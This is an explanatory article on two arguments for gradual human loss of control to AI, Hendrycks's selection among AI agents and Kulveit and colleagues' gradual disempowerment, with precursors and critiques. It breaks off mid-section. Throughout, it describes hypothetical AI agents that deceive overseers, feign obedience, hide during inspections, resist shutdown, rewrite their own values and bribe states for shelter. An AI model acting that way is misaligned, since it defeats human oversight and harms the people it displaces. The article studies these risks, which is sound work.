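# Two arguments for how humans could lose control to AI: natural selection among AI agents and gradual disempowerment

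## What the two arguments are and where they came from

In writing about AI risk, "loss of control" means a future in which people can no longer steer AI systems, or the society in which those systems do most of the work. Two arguments, one from 2023 and one from 2025, describe how this could happen gradually. In both, people hand over work and decisions to AI a little at a time, each for reasons that make sense to them, and end up unable to take them back. Neither argument depends on a single, very capable AI turning against its makers, as most accounts of loss of control do.

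The older argument comes from *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit in San Francisco. He posted the paper to the preprint server arXiv in March 2023 and revised it that July. In the paper's account, companies and armed forces compete by adopting whichever AI systems serve them best and copying what works for their rivals. Hendrycks argues that this amounts to natural selection in a general sense, which doesn't require genes, only variants that differ, resemble their predecessors and spread at different rates. Selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. "Selfish" here describes what a system does, whatever its motives, so an AI that takes over a task and leaves a person jobless often counts. Hendrycks doubts that the conditions that sometimes produce cooperation, as among ants, will hold for AI. He concludes that the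 most influential AI agents will probably be selfish, and that people will lose control of the future to them.

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision. A system told to find new ways to make money, with access to a bank account and authority to hire people, is clearly an agent, while a chatbot that drafts an email on request barely qualifies. Hendrycks worries about selection among things that can adapt their behaviour and affect the world directly. Selection among passive products is often benign. His paper's example is web browsers, where selection produced tabs and pop-up blockers. He wrote for a wide audience and argued mostly from biology, history and invented scenarios. In June 2023, *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* restated the case in a section that openly draws on the earlier paper.

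The newer argument comes from *Gradual Disempowerment*, which Jan Kulveit, of Charles University in Prague, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann, Deger Turan, David Krueger and David Duvenaud posted to arXiv in January 2025. They argue that economies, cultures and states currently serve people tolerably well, partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without human labour and thought. They call this second influence implicit alignment. AI that does the work better and more cheaply would weaken both influences. A government that lives on taxes from AI profits, for instance, would have little incentive to make sure its citizens are represented. The problem would also spread between systems, for example when companies that gain from replacing workers use the proceeds to influence policy and public opinion. Eventually people would no longer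 be able to command resources or affect outcomes, perhaps not even enough to keep themselves alive. The paper argues that this could happen without any AI seeking power or any sudden leap in ability.

In July 2025 the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main venues, published a version of the paper under a blunter title, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. The conference uses the label "Position" for papers that defend a view. The abstract changed little, but in one place "human interests" became "human preferences", which better fits the paper's definition of its central term.

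Kulveit and colleagues use the term "alignment" in two ways. AI researchers normally apply it to a machine, so that an AI system is aligned to the extent that it does what the people it answers to want. Kulveit and colleagues also apply it to societal systems, so that an economy is aligned to the extent that it produces what people want. They make no claim about whether such systems are just. AI systems can be aligned even when the economy is not. For example, every company might own AI systems that follow its instructions faithfully while companies as a whole make less and less that anyone needs. Kulveit and colleagues therefore insist that methods for making individual AI systems obey their designers will not be enough. Hendrycks had already made a similar point about groups of AIs with conflicting goals, writing that "steering an AI agent is not the same as steering the system."

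### The takeover story

Both papers contrast their arguments with roughly the following scenario. Developers build an AI system far more capable than any before it, with goals that differ from theirs. It may conceal this for a time before it abruptly acts to make itself impossible to stop. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the basic idea in *Existential Risks* (2002), which lists among the possible disasters a badly programmed superintelligence that takes over and carries out its faulty goals. Much of the later research on AI catastrophe developed around some version of this scenario.

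Hendrycks thinks a sudden takeover by a single AI is unlikely, because it requires one AI to go from roughly present-day ability to near-omnipotence before other capable AIs have had time to spread. He expects many useful systems instead, each getting better at particular tasks. His argument depends on this, since natural selection can't act on a lone AI with no rivals. Kulveit and colleagues' argument assumes much less. They still treat a sudden takeover as a danger, but describe another one that would call for different research and policies.

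The two scenarios also differ in whether they involve AIs that act against humans. Hendrycks's agents may still deceive their overseers, resist shutdown and gather power, as the AI does in the takeover story, but there are many of them. In the 2025 scenario, humans can lose control even if no AI does any of these things.

The idea of gradual scenarios is at least as old as Bostrom's paper, which included a slow catastrophe alongside the fast one. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these scenarios, describes them as a class that emerged recently, which may be true of them as a named research topic.

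### Slow catastrophes before 2023

In Bostrom's slow catastrophe, evolution wears away the things people value. Machine minds could copy themselves almost instantly, so evolution among them could run far faster than among humans. Evolution may not favor the activities people care about. Bostrom called anyone who spends resources on unproductive activities a "hobbyist", and argued that hobbyists risk losing out to competitors who put all their resources into growth.

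The hobbyists could lose in relative or absolute terms. If property rights held almost perfectly, they would keep what they had, but their share of the total would shrink. Without such protection, their holdings would shrink until they died out. Kulveit and colleagues make much the same distinction between relative disempowerment, in which people live well but lose influence, and absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. Bostrom suggested changing what selection rewards, for example by taxing the non-hobbyists. A society that did this alone would fall behind those that did not, so the remedy might require a single highest authority, which could be a democratic world government. Bostrom offered the argument as a suggestive narrative and said it was not a rigorous proof.

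Seventeen years later, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a version of the slow catastrophe that was much closer to existing technology. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) has two parts. In the first, machine learning makes society very good at pursuing whatever it can measure. Reducing reported crime is easier than reducing crime, and raising a person's reported satisfaction is easier than helping them live well. Companies, police forces and legislatures all drift towards these measurable substitutes. People patch the measures until the systems grow too complicated for human reasoning to correct. There may be no moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, and states that try to slow down fall behind economically and militarily.

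The second part concerns AI systems that seek influence. Training keeps whatever performs well, and a system that sought influence would perform well in order to gain more of it. Christiano compared these systems to patterns that arise in competitive economies and natural ecosystems, and did not claim to know how often training would produce such systems. If they became entrenched, a war or a cyberattack might set off a cascade of failures from which people could not recover.

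The first part of Christiano's post roughly anticipates the argument of Kulveit and colleagues, and the second part anticipates that of Hendrycks. But Christiano was describing what happens if researchers fail to make AI systems try to do what their users intend, while Kulveit and colleagues expect trouble even if researchers succeed. A slow start also doesn't guarantee a peaceful end. A commenter on Christiano's post objected that its wording hid the robot armies, since AI systems that end up in charge would at some point hold military force that humans could not overcome.

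*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) offers terms for describing disasters that have no single culprit. A robust agent-agnostic process is one that tends to reach the same result whichever participants carry out its steps. Andrew Critch's example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. The group still gets there if one person wanders off or different people take the lead. Critch argues that competitive pressure to produce works the same way, and tells three stories in which it ends in human extinction. Software replaces managers first in one story and engineers first in another, and in the third, banks automate themselves instead of being bypassed.

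Fixing or shutting down a particular AI system or company may therefore change nothing, because another will take its place. Critch still considered the individual agents relevant. One can explain such a disaster by what many agents did or by the pressure acting on all of them, and Critch compared the two explanations to chemical and biological accounts of the human body. Hendrycks leans towards the first explanation, since his argument ends in a prediction about what AI agents will be like, while Kulveit and colleagues lean towards the second.

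### The production web

Critch's stories were early drafts of *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), the precursor that comes closest to joining the two arguments. Critch and Stuart Russell, both computer scientists at Berkeley, published it in June 2023, three months after Hendrycks's paper first appeared. *TASRA* sorts society-wide harms from AI by who is accountable for them. It uses the story of a "production web" to illustrate harm for which nobody in particular is accountable.

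It begins with software that helps managers make decisions. Managers discover that the software can run their staff directly, and it spreads through nearly every industry, replacing even some chief executives. One company builds a version that does engineering, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years, software and robots together can do almost any job faster and more cheaply than a person. For a while, goods get cheaper, the average quality of life rises in almost every country, and most people who lose their jobs leave with generous severance pay.

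In the next stage, competition pushes companies to automate further. The more fully a company automates, the faster it can negotiate and deliver, and fast companies prefer to deal with other fast companies. Some firms keep human workers on principle but cannot match their rivals' prices. Eventually almost every company has either automated completely or closed.

Automated firms in materials, construction, utilities and freight, together with factories whose robots can build almost anything, can then get everything they need from one another. Each pursues some mix of profit, size, market share and status, which its software learned by imitating human business leaders. Human welfare is not one of these goals. It didn't need to be while companies relied on people as workers, suppliers or customers, because they had a commercial reason to keep those people alive and solvent. Companies that can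 rely entirely on one another no longer have that reason.

Auditors cannot follow what the companies are doing, and even board members cannot tell whether they are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. By the time everyone is certain that the companies are not serving humanity, people rely on the web for basic needs and cannot stop it. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen dwindle. In the best ending that Critch and Russell describe, people manage a coordinated shutdown and then endure decades of economic dislocation and possibly famine.

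The story needs both competition and the closed loop. Without competition, the firms that wanted to keep human staff could have kept them, and the web might never have formed. Competition alone would have produced highly automated companies that still had to please human buyers. Critch and Russell compare the companies to colonies that start out dependent on a home country and later become independent enough to revolt. They compare people to some ants that feed on acacia trees, lose the ability to digest anything else, and end up guarding the trees.

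The invented story is useful because it shows that its parts fit together without any AI plotting a takeover, but it doesn't show that those parts are likely. The most doubtful is the assumption that people will fail to agree on when and how far to slow down. The paper supports this mainly by pointing to oil and tobacco, industries that people built and then found very hard to regulate. Both had human owners, workers and customers with a stake in keeping them going.

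Kulveit and colleagues discuss Bostrom, Christiano, and Critch and Russell as precursors, along with the blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander, who coined the term "ascended economy" for a network of companies that runs without humans. They give Hendrycks one sentence in this discussion and do not present their paper as a revision of his. Still, each paper contains a trace of the other's main idea. Hendrycks remarks in passing that selfish people depend heavily on other people, and that AIs eventually might not. Kulveit and colleagues write that decision-makers who resist the pressure to replace humans will eventually lose their positions to those who do not.

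## Hendrycks's argument that selection favours selfish AI agents

Hendrycks argues from two premises that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish. The first is that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, because competition wears down safety measures. The second is that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, and that AI lacks the special circumstances in which selection produces altruism instead.

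Hendrycks states this argument with varying confidence. In the paper, he writes that selection "may" dominate. In lecture slides on the same argument, he writes that it will, and that advanced AIs will be selfish. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* uses "could" and "may", and adds that the pressure will be high if AIs adapt rapidly or competition is intense. The cautious wording is easier to defend because most of his evidence supports the claim that selection will occur, and much less of it concerns how strong selection will be.

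Hendrycks illustrates the process with a story about side-constraints, the rules that limit how an agent may pursue its goal. Companies give agents goals such as planning a marketing campaign. Careful companies add "don't break the law", and less responsible ones add "don't get caught breaking the law". An agent with the looser rule may seldom break the law, but it does better when breaking the law is useful and nobody notices. Its owner gets ahead of rivals, who then copy the agent. Meanwhile, people stop checking work that has needed no correction for months, and eventually AIs take over the design of new AIs.

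An agent with laxer rules has more options and can always ignore the extra ones, so it should do at least as well as a more constrained rival, provided it can tell when it would get caught. The rest of the argument depends on selection repeating over generations. Animals evolve slowly because their generations are long, but Hendrycks thinks several generations of AI could pass within minutes.

### The three conditions

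To show that selection applies to AI, Hendrycks uses three conditions from the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin. The members of a population must differ in their traits (variation), later members must resemble earlier ones (retention), and some variants must spread faster than others (differential fitness). His 2025 textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, gives a non-biological example, an 18th-century French tune. People found it catchy, Mozart wrote a version of it, and children now sing it as "Twinkle Twinkle" and the alphabet song, while most of the songs it competed with are forgotten.

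Hendrycks's evidence for variation is mostly that different customers want different things. An army wants agents for defence, a company wants profit, and individuals will adjust a general assistant to suit themselves. Several AIs can also work in parallel where a single one would be a bottleneck. He adds that variety is useful because a group of models usually predicts better than any one of them, and because a mixed population is less likely to fail all at once, like a field sown with several strains of seed. But showing that variety would be useful isn't quite the same as showing that it will exist.

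Hendrycks also describes a world with little variation among AIs, though he considers it highly improbable. In his story, a lab called OpenMind discovers a simple algorithm that can learn any task and sells it cheaply enough to discourage rivals. The lab therefore determines the character of nearly every capable AI. A milder version, in which thousands of firms run agents built on the same few models, is easier to believe. Those agents would have different instructions and tools but share most of what produces their behaviour. Selection would then act mostly on differences in their instructions, because there would be only a few models to select among.

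Retention is the easiest condition to satisfy, because any similarity between one generation and the next is enough. Developers adapt their older models and imitate their competitors' successes. Even when they train a model from scratch, they reuse architectures, datasets and training environments. AIs can also imitate other AIs or produce training data for their successors. The condition holds even when progress is very fast, since that only means that many generations, each similar to the last, pass in a short time. But meeting it doesn't establish much, because the argument depends on particular traits being retained. If a rival copies an agent because of its sales figures, the copy must also inherit the agent's willingness to cheat.

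Hendrycks defines an AI's fitness as how much it spreads, whether because people copy it, imitate it or keep using it. Accuracy, low cost and usefulness raise fitness, and merely seeming useful can too. People who train an AI reward the answers they believe to be true, so an AI that knows more than they do can gain by telling them what they expect to hear. Being hard to switch off also raises fitness, so an AI built into a company's daily operations is more likely to be around next year than one that is easy to deactivate. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* adds a case that already exists, in which platforms keep and refine the recommendation algorithms that hold users' attention longest and drop the others.

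So the condition holds, but the list includes both welcome and unwelcome traits, and the condition alone isn't enough to predict which will matter more. Hendrycks finds the record so far discouraging because he thinks competition has already eroded safety.

The textbook briefly raises an important complication. Hendrycks describes safety-minded researchers who start to behave like their less careful competitors because they expect to lose ground otherwise. He notes that this is not actual selection, since losing to a competitor would not destroy the researchers. The expectation of losing still puts pressure on them, and may act faster than selection, but it works through foresight rather than the unequal copying in Lewontin's scheme. Unlike birds competing for seeds, people who foresee a race to the bottom can sometimes agree to stop it.

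Selection among AIs would make some AIs more common than others. Hendrycks also claims, in his paper's title, that selection favours AIs over humans, and he supports this by comparing the two. Computer chips operate at least a million times faster than neurons, so in one second an AI would get the equivalent of about 11 days of human thinking time. An AI can copy itself without limit, while producing a human adult takes nine months of pregnancy and about twenty years of upbringing. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* asks readers to imagine a new species of human that doesn't age, thinks 30% faster every year, and can produce adult offspring instantly for a few thousand dollars. Such a species would presumably end up with most of the influence.

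The comparison works for influence but less well for biological fitness. When an AI takes over a job, there are fewer positions for people to hold, but that doesn't in itself reduce the number of people. Hendrycks treats automation as the sign that selection is favouring AIs. On this reading, humans and AIs compete for roles, and employers select between them.

### A stricter version

In an appendix, Hendrycks restates the conditions more carefully, following the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. In a population with distinct generations, a trait will evolve by natural selection if it varies among individuals and correlates with how much information they leave behind, partly because the trait helps that information spread. The variation must also survive copying "without developmental bias", which means roughly that the process of making a new individual doesn't itself push the trait in one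 direction.

The causal clause rules out traits that become more common without contributing to success. Suppose the firms with the best sales teams happen to sell agents with lax rules. Lax rules will become more common, even though they did not attract customers. *Price's equation made clear* explains more generally that some statistical associations between a trait and success are not selection, although every kind of selection can appear as such an association.

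The clause about bias may be harder to satisfy. If developers put each new model through the same safety training, whatever its predecessor was like, they push every generation in the same direction, which the clause excludes. Hendrycks illustrates the conditions with a table of ten things that evolve, including languages, car designs and AI agents, but the entries cover only the looser conditions of variation, retention and differential fitness. AIs that failed the stricter test could still undergo selection, because the conditions are sufficient and he doesn't present them as necessary, but the proof alone would no longer show that they do.

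### The Price equation

For mathematical support Hendrycks turns to an equation that the population geneticist George Price derived around 1970. In its simple form, which assumes that copies have exactly the same trait as their originals, it reads:

change in mean trait = Cov(fitness, trait) / mean fitness

Cov stands for covariance, a measure of how much two quantities rise and fall together. If individuals with more of a trait tend to leave more copies, the covariance is positive and the trait's average rises.

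In an example with invented numbers, one agent in ten follows the weak constraint "don't get caught breaking the law", and the other nine follow the strict constraint "don't break the law". Weakly constrained agents have a trait value of 1 and strictly constrained agents have 0, so the mean trait is the weakly constrained agents' share, 0.10. In each round of adoption, a weakly constrained agent leaves 1.2 copies on average and a strictly constrained agent leaves 1.0.

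Mean fitness is then 0.1 × 1.2 + 0.9 × 1.0 = 1.02. The covariance is the mean of fitness times trait minus the product of the two means, which is 0.12 − (1.02 × 0.10) = 0.018. Dividing the covariance by mean fitness gives 0.0176, so the weak agents' share rises from 10% to 11.8% after one round.

The ratio of weak agents to strict ones starts at one to nine and grows by a fifth every round. Weak agents make up 22% of the population after five rounds and 41% after ten. They pass half in the thirteenth round and nine-tenths in the twenty-fifth. Companies can cause this shift just by continuing to copy what performs well, even if nobody likes law-breaking.

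The result is sensitive to the fitness advantage. If weak agents leave 1.02 copies instead of 1.2, they need 111 rounds to reach a majority. If they leave 0.98, because fines and lost customers outweigh the gains, they dwindle. Everything specific to AI is contained in that number, which can't be derived from the equation. *Natural Selection beyond Life?*, a workshop report on selection outside biology, calls the equation "purely descriptive" for this reason. *The Mathematics of Evolution* (2022) records a dispute in which Martin Nowak and Roger Highfield dismissed it as a tautology and the biologist Steven Frank replied that this was a strength. Both sides have a point when it comes to Hendrycks's argument. The equation applies to AI agents because it applies to anything that can be counted and copied, so the fact that it applies is no evidence that bad traits will spread.

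In the textbook, Hendrycks gives the fuller form:

change in mean trait = Cov(relative fitness, trait) + average change from original to copy, weighted by fitness

The equation no longer divides by mean fitness because relative fitness already includes that division. *The genetical theory of multilevel selection* calls the two parts selection and transmission. Each of Lewontin's conditions affects one of these parts. If agents don't vary, or if they all spread equally fast, the selection part is zero. If copies don't resemble their originals, the transmission part can cancel the effect of selection.

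A modest rate of correction can cancel the effect of selection. Suppose that in every round people find and correct 15% of the new weak-constraint copies. The selection part is still +0.0176, but the transmission part is now −0.15 × 0.12 / 1.02, or −0.0176, so the weak-constraint agents stay at 10% indefinitely. If people correct only 10% of the copies, the share rises to 40% and stays there. If they correct more than one in six, weak constraints die out. Hendrycks would doubt that people could keep this up, partly because agents that benefit from not getting caught also benefit from hiding during inspections. His doubt may be justified, but it concerns how well people can inspect AIs, and the Lewontin conditions have no bearing on that.

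### What counts as selfish

Hendrycks first supports the premise that selection produces selfishness with examples from animals. The lancet liver fluke, a parasite of grazing animals, infects an ant and makes it climb a blade of grass, where a cow or sheep will eat it. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males, because the mothers are then ready to mate sooner. A gene for kindness to all cubs would soon be outcompeted. Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it spreads an individual's own information, often at the expense of others, whatever the individual intends, so both examples count even though neither animal means harm in a moral sense.

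From what he calls the information-centred view, Hendrycks counts a worker bee that dies stinging an intruder as selfish, even though she looks altruistic, because the queen and the other bees in the hive carry much of the same genetic information and her death helps that information survive. The textbook develops this into an "information's eye view", which generalises the biologist Richard Dawkins's proposal that evolution is better understood as competition between genes than between organisms. For AI, the relevant information might be code, or a way of behaving that one system picks up from another.

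The textbook also explains why altruism tends not to last. In a group of foxes that share all their food, one might steal from the common store in a lean season to feed her own cubs, who survive while others starve. If the cubs inherit her habit, the next generation contains more thieves. When food is plentiful, stealing brings little advantage and the other foxes may punish it. Hendrycks therefore expects selfishness to grow with the intensity of selection, which makes the second premise a matter of degree as well.

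Hendrycks counts a wide range of AI behaviour as selfish. One of his examples, an AI that pretends to be obedient until it is powerful enough to stop pretending, is selfish in the ordinary sense. His other examples include an AI so charming that its users object to switching it off, one that helps engineers build better but less understandable models, and one that does a job well enough to leave a person unemployed, though it may not even have a concept of a human being.

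This breadth makes the premise easy to accept but weakens the conclusions drawn from it. *Evolutionary Pressures*, a study page that accompanies the AI Safety Book textbook, states that natural selection has no mechanism for altruism at the level of information like the one it has at the level of organisms. That is largely true by definition, because information that helps copies of itself elsewhere counts as selfish, which leaves almost nothing that could count as altruistic. On this reading, the premise comes close to the observation that whatever spreads best will become most common. The phrase "at the expense of others" adds some content, but it also covers steam drills, which displaced men who drilled by hand.

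The conclusions that worry people are much more specific. Early in the paper, Hendrycks describes selfish agents as ones that "will have no motivation to cooperate with humans", and elsewhere he expects them to deceive and seek power. None of this follows from selfishness as he defines it. An efficient accounting program that displaces a clerk has no motivation either way. In an appendix, he explains that selfishness needn't involve seeking power or even self-preservation. Elephants evolve to be smaller and weaker where there are no predators, and an animal may die for its relatives. The claims about deception and power-seeking therefore need separate evidence that these behaviours help an AI spread, and evidence about automation doesn't show that they do.

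The broad sense of "selfish" is useful because a definition that required intent would miss some harms. Someone who can no longer earn a living because of AI is just as badly off if the AI didn't intend it. The broad sense supports a forecast that AI will displace people, which is close to what Kulveit and colleagues predict without relying on selfish agents.

### Why AIs would cooperate with one another and not with people

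Evolution has also produced plenty of cooperation, which is an obvious objection to Hendrycks's argument. Vampire bats regurgitate blood for companions that have failed to feed, and in some chain-forming bacteria about one cell in ten kills itself to supply the others with nitrogen. Hendrycks goes through the standard explanations for such behaviour and argues that each would lead AIs to cooperate with other AIs but not with people.

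Direct reciprocity is the exchange of favours. According to the textbook, it is worthwhile only when the chance of meeting again exceeds the cost of the favour divided by the benefit. If a favour costs 1 and the benefit is 5, any chance above 20% is enough. If the benefit is only 1.25, the chance must be above 80%, and if it is less than 1, no number of meetings will make the exchange worthwhile. Hendrycks expects the value of human favours to fall in this way as AIs improve. A person might take hours to return a favour that another AI could return in seconds. He points out that people rarely cooperate with ravens because ravens have little to offer them.

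In trade theory, two parties can both gain from trade even when one is better at everything, so long as they differ in what they are relatively good at. So AIs' superiority alone wouldn't make human help worthless. But that help could still be worth less to an AI than the time it would lose waiting for a slow human partner, which would be enough for Hendrycks's argument. His argument also implies that reciprocity protects people while they remain useful, which could be a long time.

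Indirect reciprocity works through reputation. Cleaner fish that eat the parasites on other fish, and leave the nourishing mucus alone, attract more clients. AIs could similarly track one another's reputations. But a good reputation earns help only from those who expect to gain by giving it, so people face the same difficulty as before. The textbook adds that concern for reputation makes people vulnerable to blackmail, and that an AI might benefit from a reputation for ruthlessness.

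Kin selection explains sacrifices for relatives. The biologist W. D. Hamilton's rule is that helping can evolve when

relatedness × benefit to the relative > cost to the helper

Full siblings have a relatedness of one half, so selection favours helping a sibling when the benefit is more than twice the cost. The paper reverses the rule by requiring the cost-benefit ratio to be greater than relatedness. Taken literally, this would favour the greatest sacrifices for strangers. The textbook gives the rule correctly, and the error doesn't affect Hendrycks's use of it. He reasons that humans are more closely related to cows than to any AI, and that with relatedness near zero, even a small cost would require an enormous benefit to justify it. But AIs that share code might look after one another.

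Hendrycks's information-centred view complicates the comparison with cows, which is about genes. If ideas and habits count as information, an AI that has learned from human writing has much information in common with people. Hendrycks could answer that such an AI already carries that information and can copy it without keeping any people around, which is probably right. Even so, the comparison doesn't settle how related an AI is to the people whose culture it has absorbed.

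Group selection is the idea that groups of cooperators outcompete other groups. According to the textbook, biologists contest most of the proposed examples. If group selection does occur, Hendrycks expects all-AI groups to outcompete groups of humans and AIs once humans no longer contribute anything. Variety can help a group, as it does a jury, but he argues that adding humans to a group of AIs would then help no more than adding toddlers to a jury of adults. He also points out that group selection tends to worsen relations between groups, as with chimpanzees, which treat their own troop well but attack others mercilessly.

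AIs could also use cooperation against people. The textbook describes a scenario in which an AI causes a large catastrophe and governments agree that they should all rein in autonomous AIs. The AIs then offer rewards to any state that shelters them. Each state that accepts weakens the coalition and makes the offer more attractive to the rest. Every deal is honest reciprocity between an AI and some group of humans, but together the deals prevent humans from acting jointly.

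Hendrycks also considers the hope that more intelligent AIs will be more moral. He argues that people could rely on this only if moral truths exist, reason can discover them, acting on them is good for humans, and AIs that know them act on them. He finds none of these conditions certain. For example, an AI that concluded it should maximise total pleasure might replace people with beings that need less space and energy. He has more hope for incentives, artificial consciences and institutions, and bases his remedies on them.

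These arguments show that people shouldn't count on AIs to develop goodwill towards them by the same routes that animals took. They apply mainly to a late stage, when AIs deal mostly with other AIs and decide which AIs get resources. Before that, a disposition to help people can spread simply because people are the customers.

### Fitness convergence

In the most extreme outcome Hendrycks describes, AIs can rewrite their own values, and some might change themselves to value their own propagation directly. An AI that also cared about beauty or its users' happiness would spend effort on things that don't help it spread, and would lose ground to one that cared only about spreading. Over time, the remaining AIs would value only fitness. Hendrycks calls this fitness convergence, and the resulting AIs fitness maximizers. Bostrom's hobbyists lose to single-minded competitors for the same reason.

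The name "fitness convergence" plays on "instrumental convergence", the older idea in AI safety that agents with very different final goals will pursue many of the same means, such as money, computing power and staying switched on, because these help with almost any goal. Those agents keep their different final goals, whereas under fitness convergence the final goals themselves disappear.

Fitness convergence is a bigger step than the rest of the argument requires. Selection acts on what agents do, and many different values can lead to the same behaviour. The liver fluke spreads effectively without valuing anything. An AI that sincerely wanted to do good accounting might win more customers than one that wanted only to multiply and had to hide it. Fitness convergence seems most plausible where AIs control their own reproduction and competition is so intense that an AI can't survive if it puts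 even a little effort into anything else. Under weaker competition, an AI could pursue other goals and still survive.

### How the argument differs from earlier ones

In a table in the appendix, Hendrycks lists twelve contrasts between his view and what he calls the view that unreliable training causes misalignment. Six of them account for most of the difference.

| | "Unreliable training" view | Hendrycks's evolutionary view |
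|---|---|---|
| What an advanced AI resembles | An optimizer | A form of life |
| Which AIs matter | The one in the top lab's server room | Many, acting in the world |
| Intent | AIs will intend to disempower humanity | AIs can behave selfishly with or without intent |
| Misalignment | Any amount leads to doom | Some amount is inevitable |
| Where goals lead | Instrumental convergence | Fitness convergence |
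| Remedy | One airtight solution | A range of social and technical measures |

The left-hand column describes earlier accounts uncharitably, and few researchers would accept every line of it, but it reflects a real disagreement. Hendrycks objects that those accounts depend on something going wrong in training, such as an AI coming to value power for its own sake when its designers wanted it only as a means. He thinks these mechanisms are fragile, whereas selection is robust. He also thinks competition among AIs makes some of the older scenarios less likely, including the standard example of an AI that takes over the world to make paperclips. He doubts that an agent with such a senseless obsession would do well among rivals without one.

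Hendrycks leaves out the researcher Stephen Omohundro's 2008 argument that AIs will have a strong drive to preserve themselves unless people deliberately build them otherwise. That argument involves neither selection nor an accident of training. It is about what it makes sense for a single agent to do, so it would hold even if only one agent existed. *The Selfish Machine*, a philosophical discussion of Hendrycks's case, keeps the two arguments separate.

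Hendrycks claims that his version makes the risk "a question of degree" and no longer a matter of speculation, because AIs will meet the Lewontin conditions and selection is therefore certain to act on them. This is less of an advance than it sounds, because by his own account car designs meet the conditions too, and he doesn't think they threaten anyone. He explains that AI agents are different because they can act on the world, might manage without humans, and compete with humans directly.

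Hendrycks holds that anyone who considers selection pressure on AIs negligible must argue that AIs will adapt slowly, that there won't be many different ones, and that there won't be much competition. But a critic could grant fast adaptation, great variety and fierce competition, and still deny that selfish AIs will win, because strong selection can also favour traits that people want. The result depends on who or what does the selecting, and at present people do much of it by choosing which AIs to build, buy and keep. Hendrycks answers that people under competitive pressure choose whatever keeps them competitive, so their choices amount to natural selection anyway.

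## The reply that people select AIs for the traits they want

In April 2023, within weeks of Hendrycks's paper, the economist Tyler Cowen responded to it in a post on the blog Marginal Revolution, *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* He objected that the paper relied on a series of verbal arguments when it needed a formal model. Evolutionary biology and economics both have plenty of formal models of competition. Cowen could not see why Hendrycks, who by Cowen's account put the probability of doom above 80%, had drawn such an extreme conclusion without building one. He asked for a model with two features that he considered very basic.

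People spread the AIs that please them. Users moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 because they liked the results better, so AIs will evolve to please, at least for a while. Cowen granted that some people might want ruthless AIs, but he doubted that many do, since few employers look for ruthless assistants. Demand would depend on the job, and trading software might turn out more ruthless than secretarial software. A model would therefore have to start from how much ruthlessness people want in their AI agents. In his story about side-constraints, Hendrycks assumes that they want a lot, at least among firms that can profit from breaking the law without getting caught.

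Cowen's other feature is the incentive contract. In economics, a "principal" is someone who hires an "agent" and can't watch everything the agent does. Suppose careful work takes effort that the agent values at 10 and adds 30, on average, to the principal's profit. On a flat wage, the agent gains 10 by shirking. If the agent instead pays the principal a fixed fee and keeps whatever the business earns, it works carefully because doing so leaves it 20 better off on average. This gives the best achievable result when the agent is risk-neutral, meaning that it cares only about its average earnings. A risk-averse agent dislikes pay that depends on luck, so the principal has to guarantee it some income, and it then works less hard than would be ideal. Cowen expected such AIs to do a fair amount of work anyway, because people would stop investing in AIs that did none, and selection would then weed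 those AIs out.

The contract argument is the weaker of the two. It requires an AI that wants something people can give or withhold. Continued use might be that thing, but then the contract is just another way for customers to select AIs. Contracts also deal with shirking, which isn't Hendrycks's main worry. If breaking the law adds 5 to profits and nobody finds out, an agent that keeps the profits has a strong incentive to break it. An owner who can then charge the agent a higher fee has little reason to object, and the losses fall on people outside the contract.

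The Price equation in Hendrycks's later textbook isn't the model Cowen wanted, because Cowen was asking where the fitness numbers come from.

### Darwinian spaces

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich developed a fuller version of the idea that people do the selecting. In *The Selfish Machine*, which had appeared in *Philosophical Studies* by early 2025, they accept that AIs meet the three Lewontin conditions but object that these conditions are a bare minimum. Very different processes can meet them, and only some of those processes tend to produce selfish creatures.

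To sort these processes they borrow Godfrey-Smith's idea of a "Darwinian space". Imagine plotting every evolving population on a graph with several axes. In one corner are textbook cases of natural selection, such as a population of wild animals, and marginal cases lie further out. Slime moulds are marginal because they have no clear divide between generations. Empires compete and some outgrow others, but they don't have offspring. Most computer viruses copy themselves without mutating. Some axes concern the mechanics of reproduction, such as whether only specialised cells (eggs and sperm, for example) contribute to the next generation. Another is how far success depends on an individual's own traits and how far on luck. The axes that Boudry and Friederich apply most directly to AI are these:

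| | Textbook natural selection | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Source of variation | Copying errors and recombination | Unclear, perhaps mostly deliberate changes by designers |
| Size of changes | Mostly small steps | Often large leaps or complete redesigns |
| Inheritance | From one or two parents | From many sources, including rivals' products |
| Direction | No foresight | Designers who can partly predict what a change will do, and who choose what to keep |

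The inheritance row doesn't clearly help Boudry and Friederich, who argue that natural selection weakens when developers share improvements so freely that lines of descent become tangled. Rob Brooks draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same fact in *The evolution of AI* (Open Forum, 2026). Bacteria can pick up genes for antibiotic resistance from quite different bacteria without waiting for the right mutation, and an AI might similarly find and incorporate useful code. A population can differ greatly from the textbook case of natural selection and acquire dangerous traits faster because of it. Large leaps aren't reassuring either if they lead to something harmful.

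So nearly everything depends on direction, as Boudry and Friederich say. They also think who does the selecting matters more than where the variation comes from. Even if mutations are completely random, a breeder will still get gentle dogs by keeping the gentle ones.

### Domestication

Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats barely meet that standard, since most choose their own mates, but Boudry and Friederich think AI meets it easily. People decide which models to build and release. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and making slightly altered copies of itself. People also usually try to weed out models that deceive users or resist instructions.

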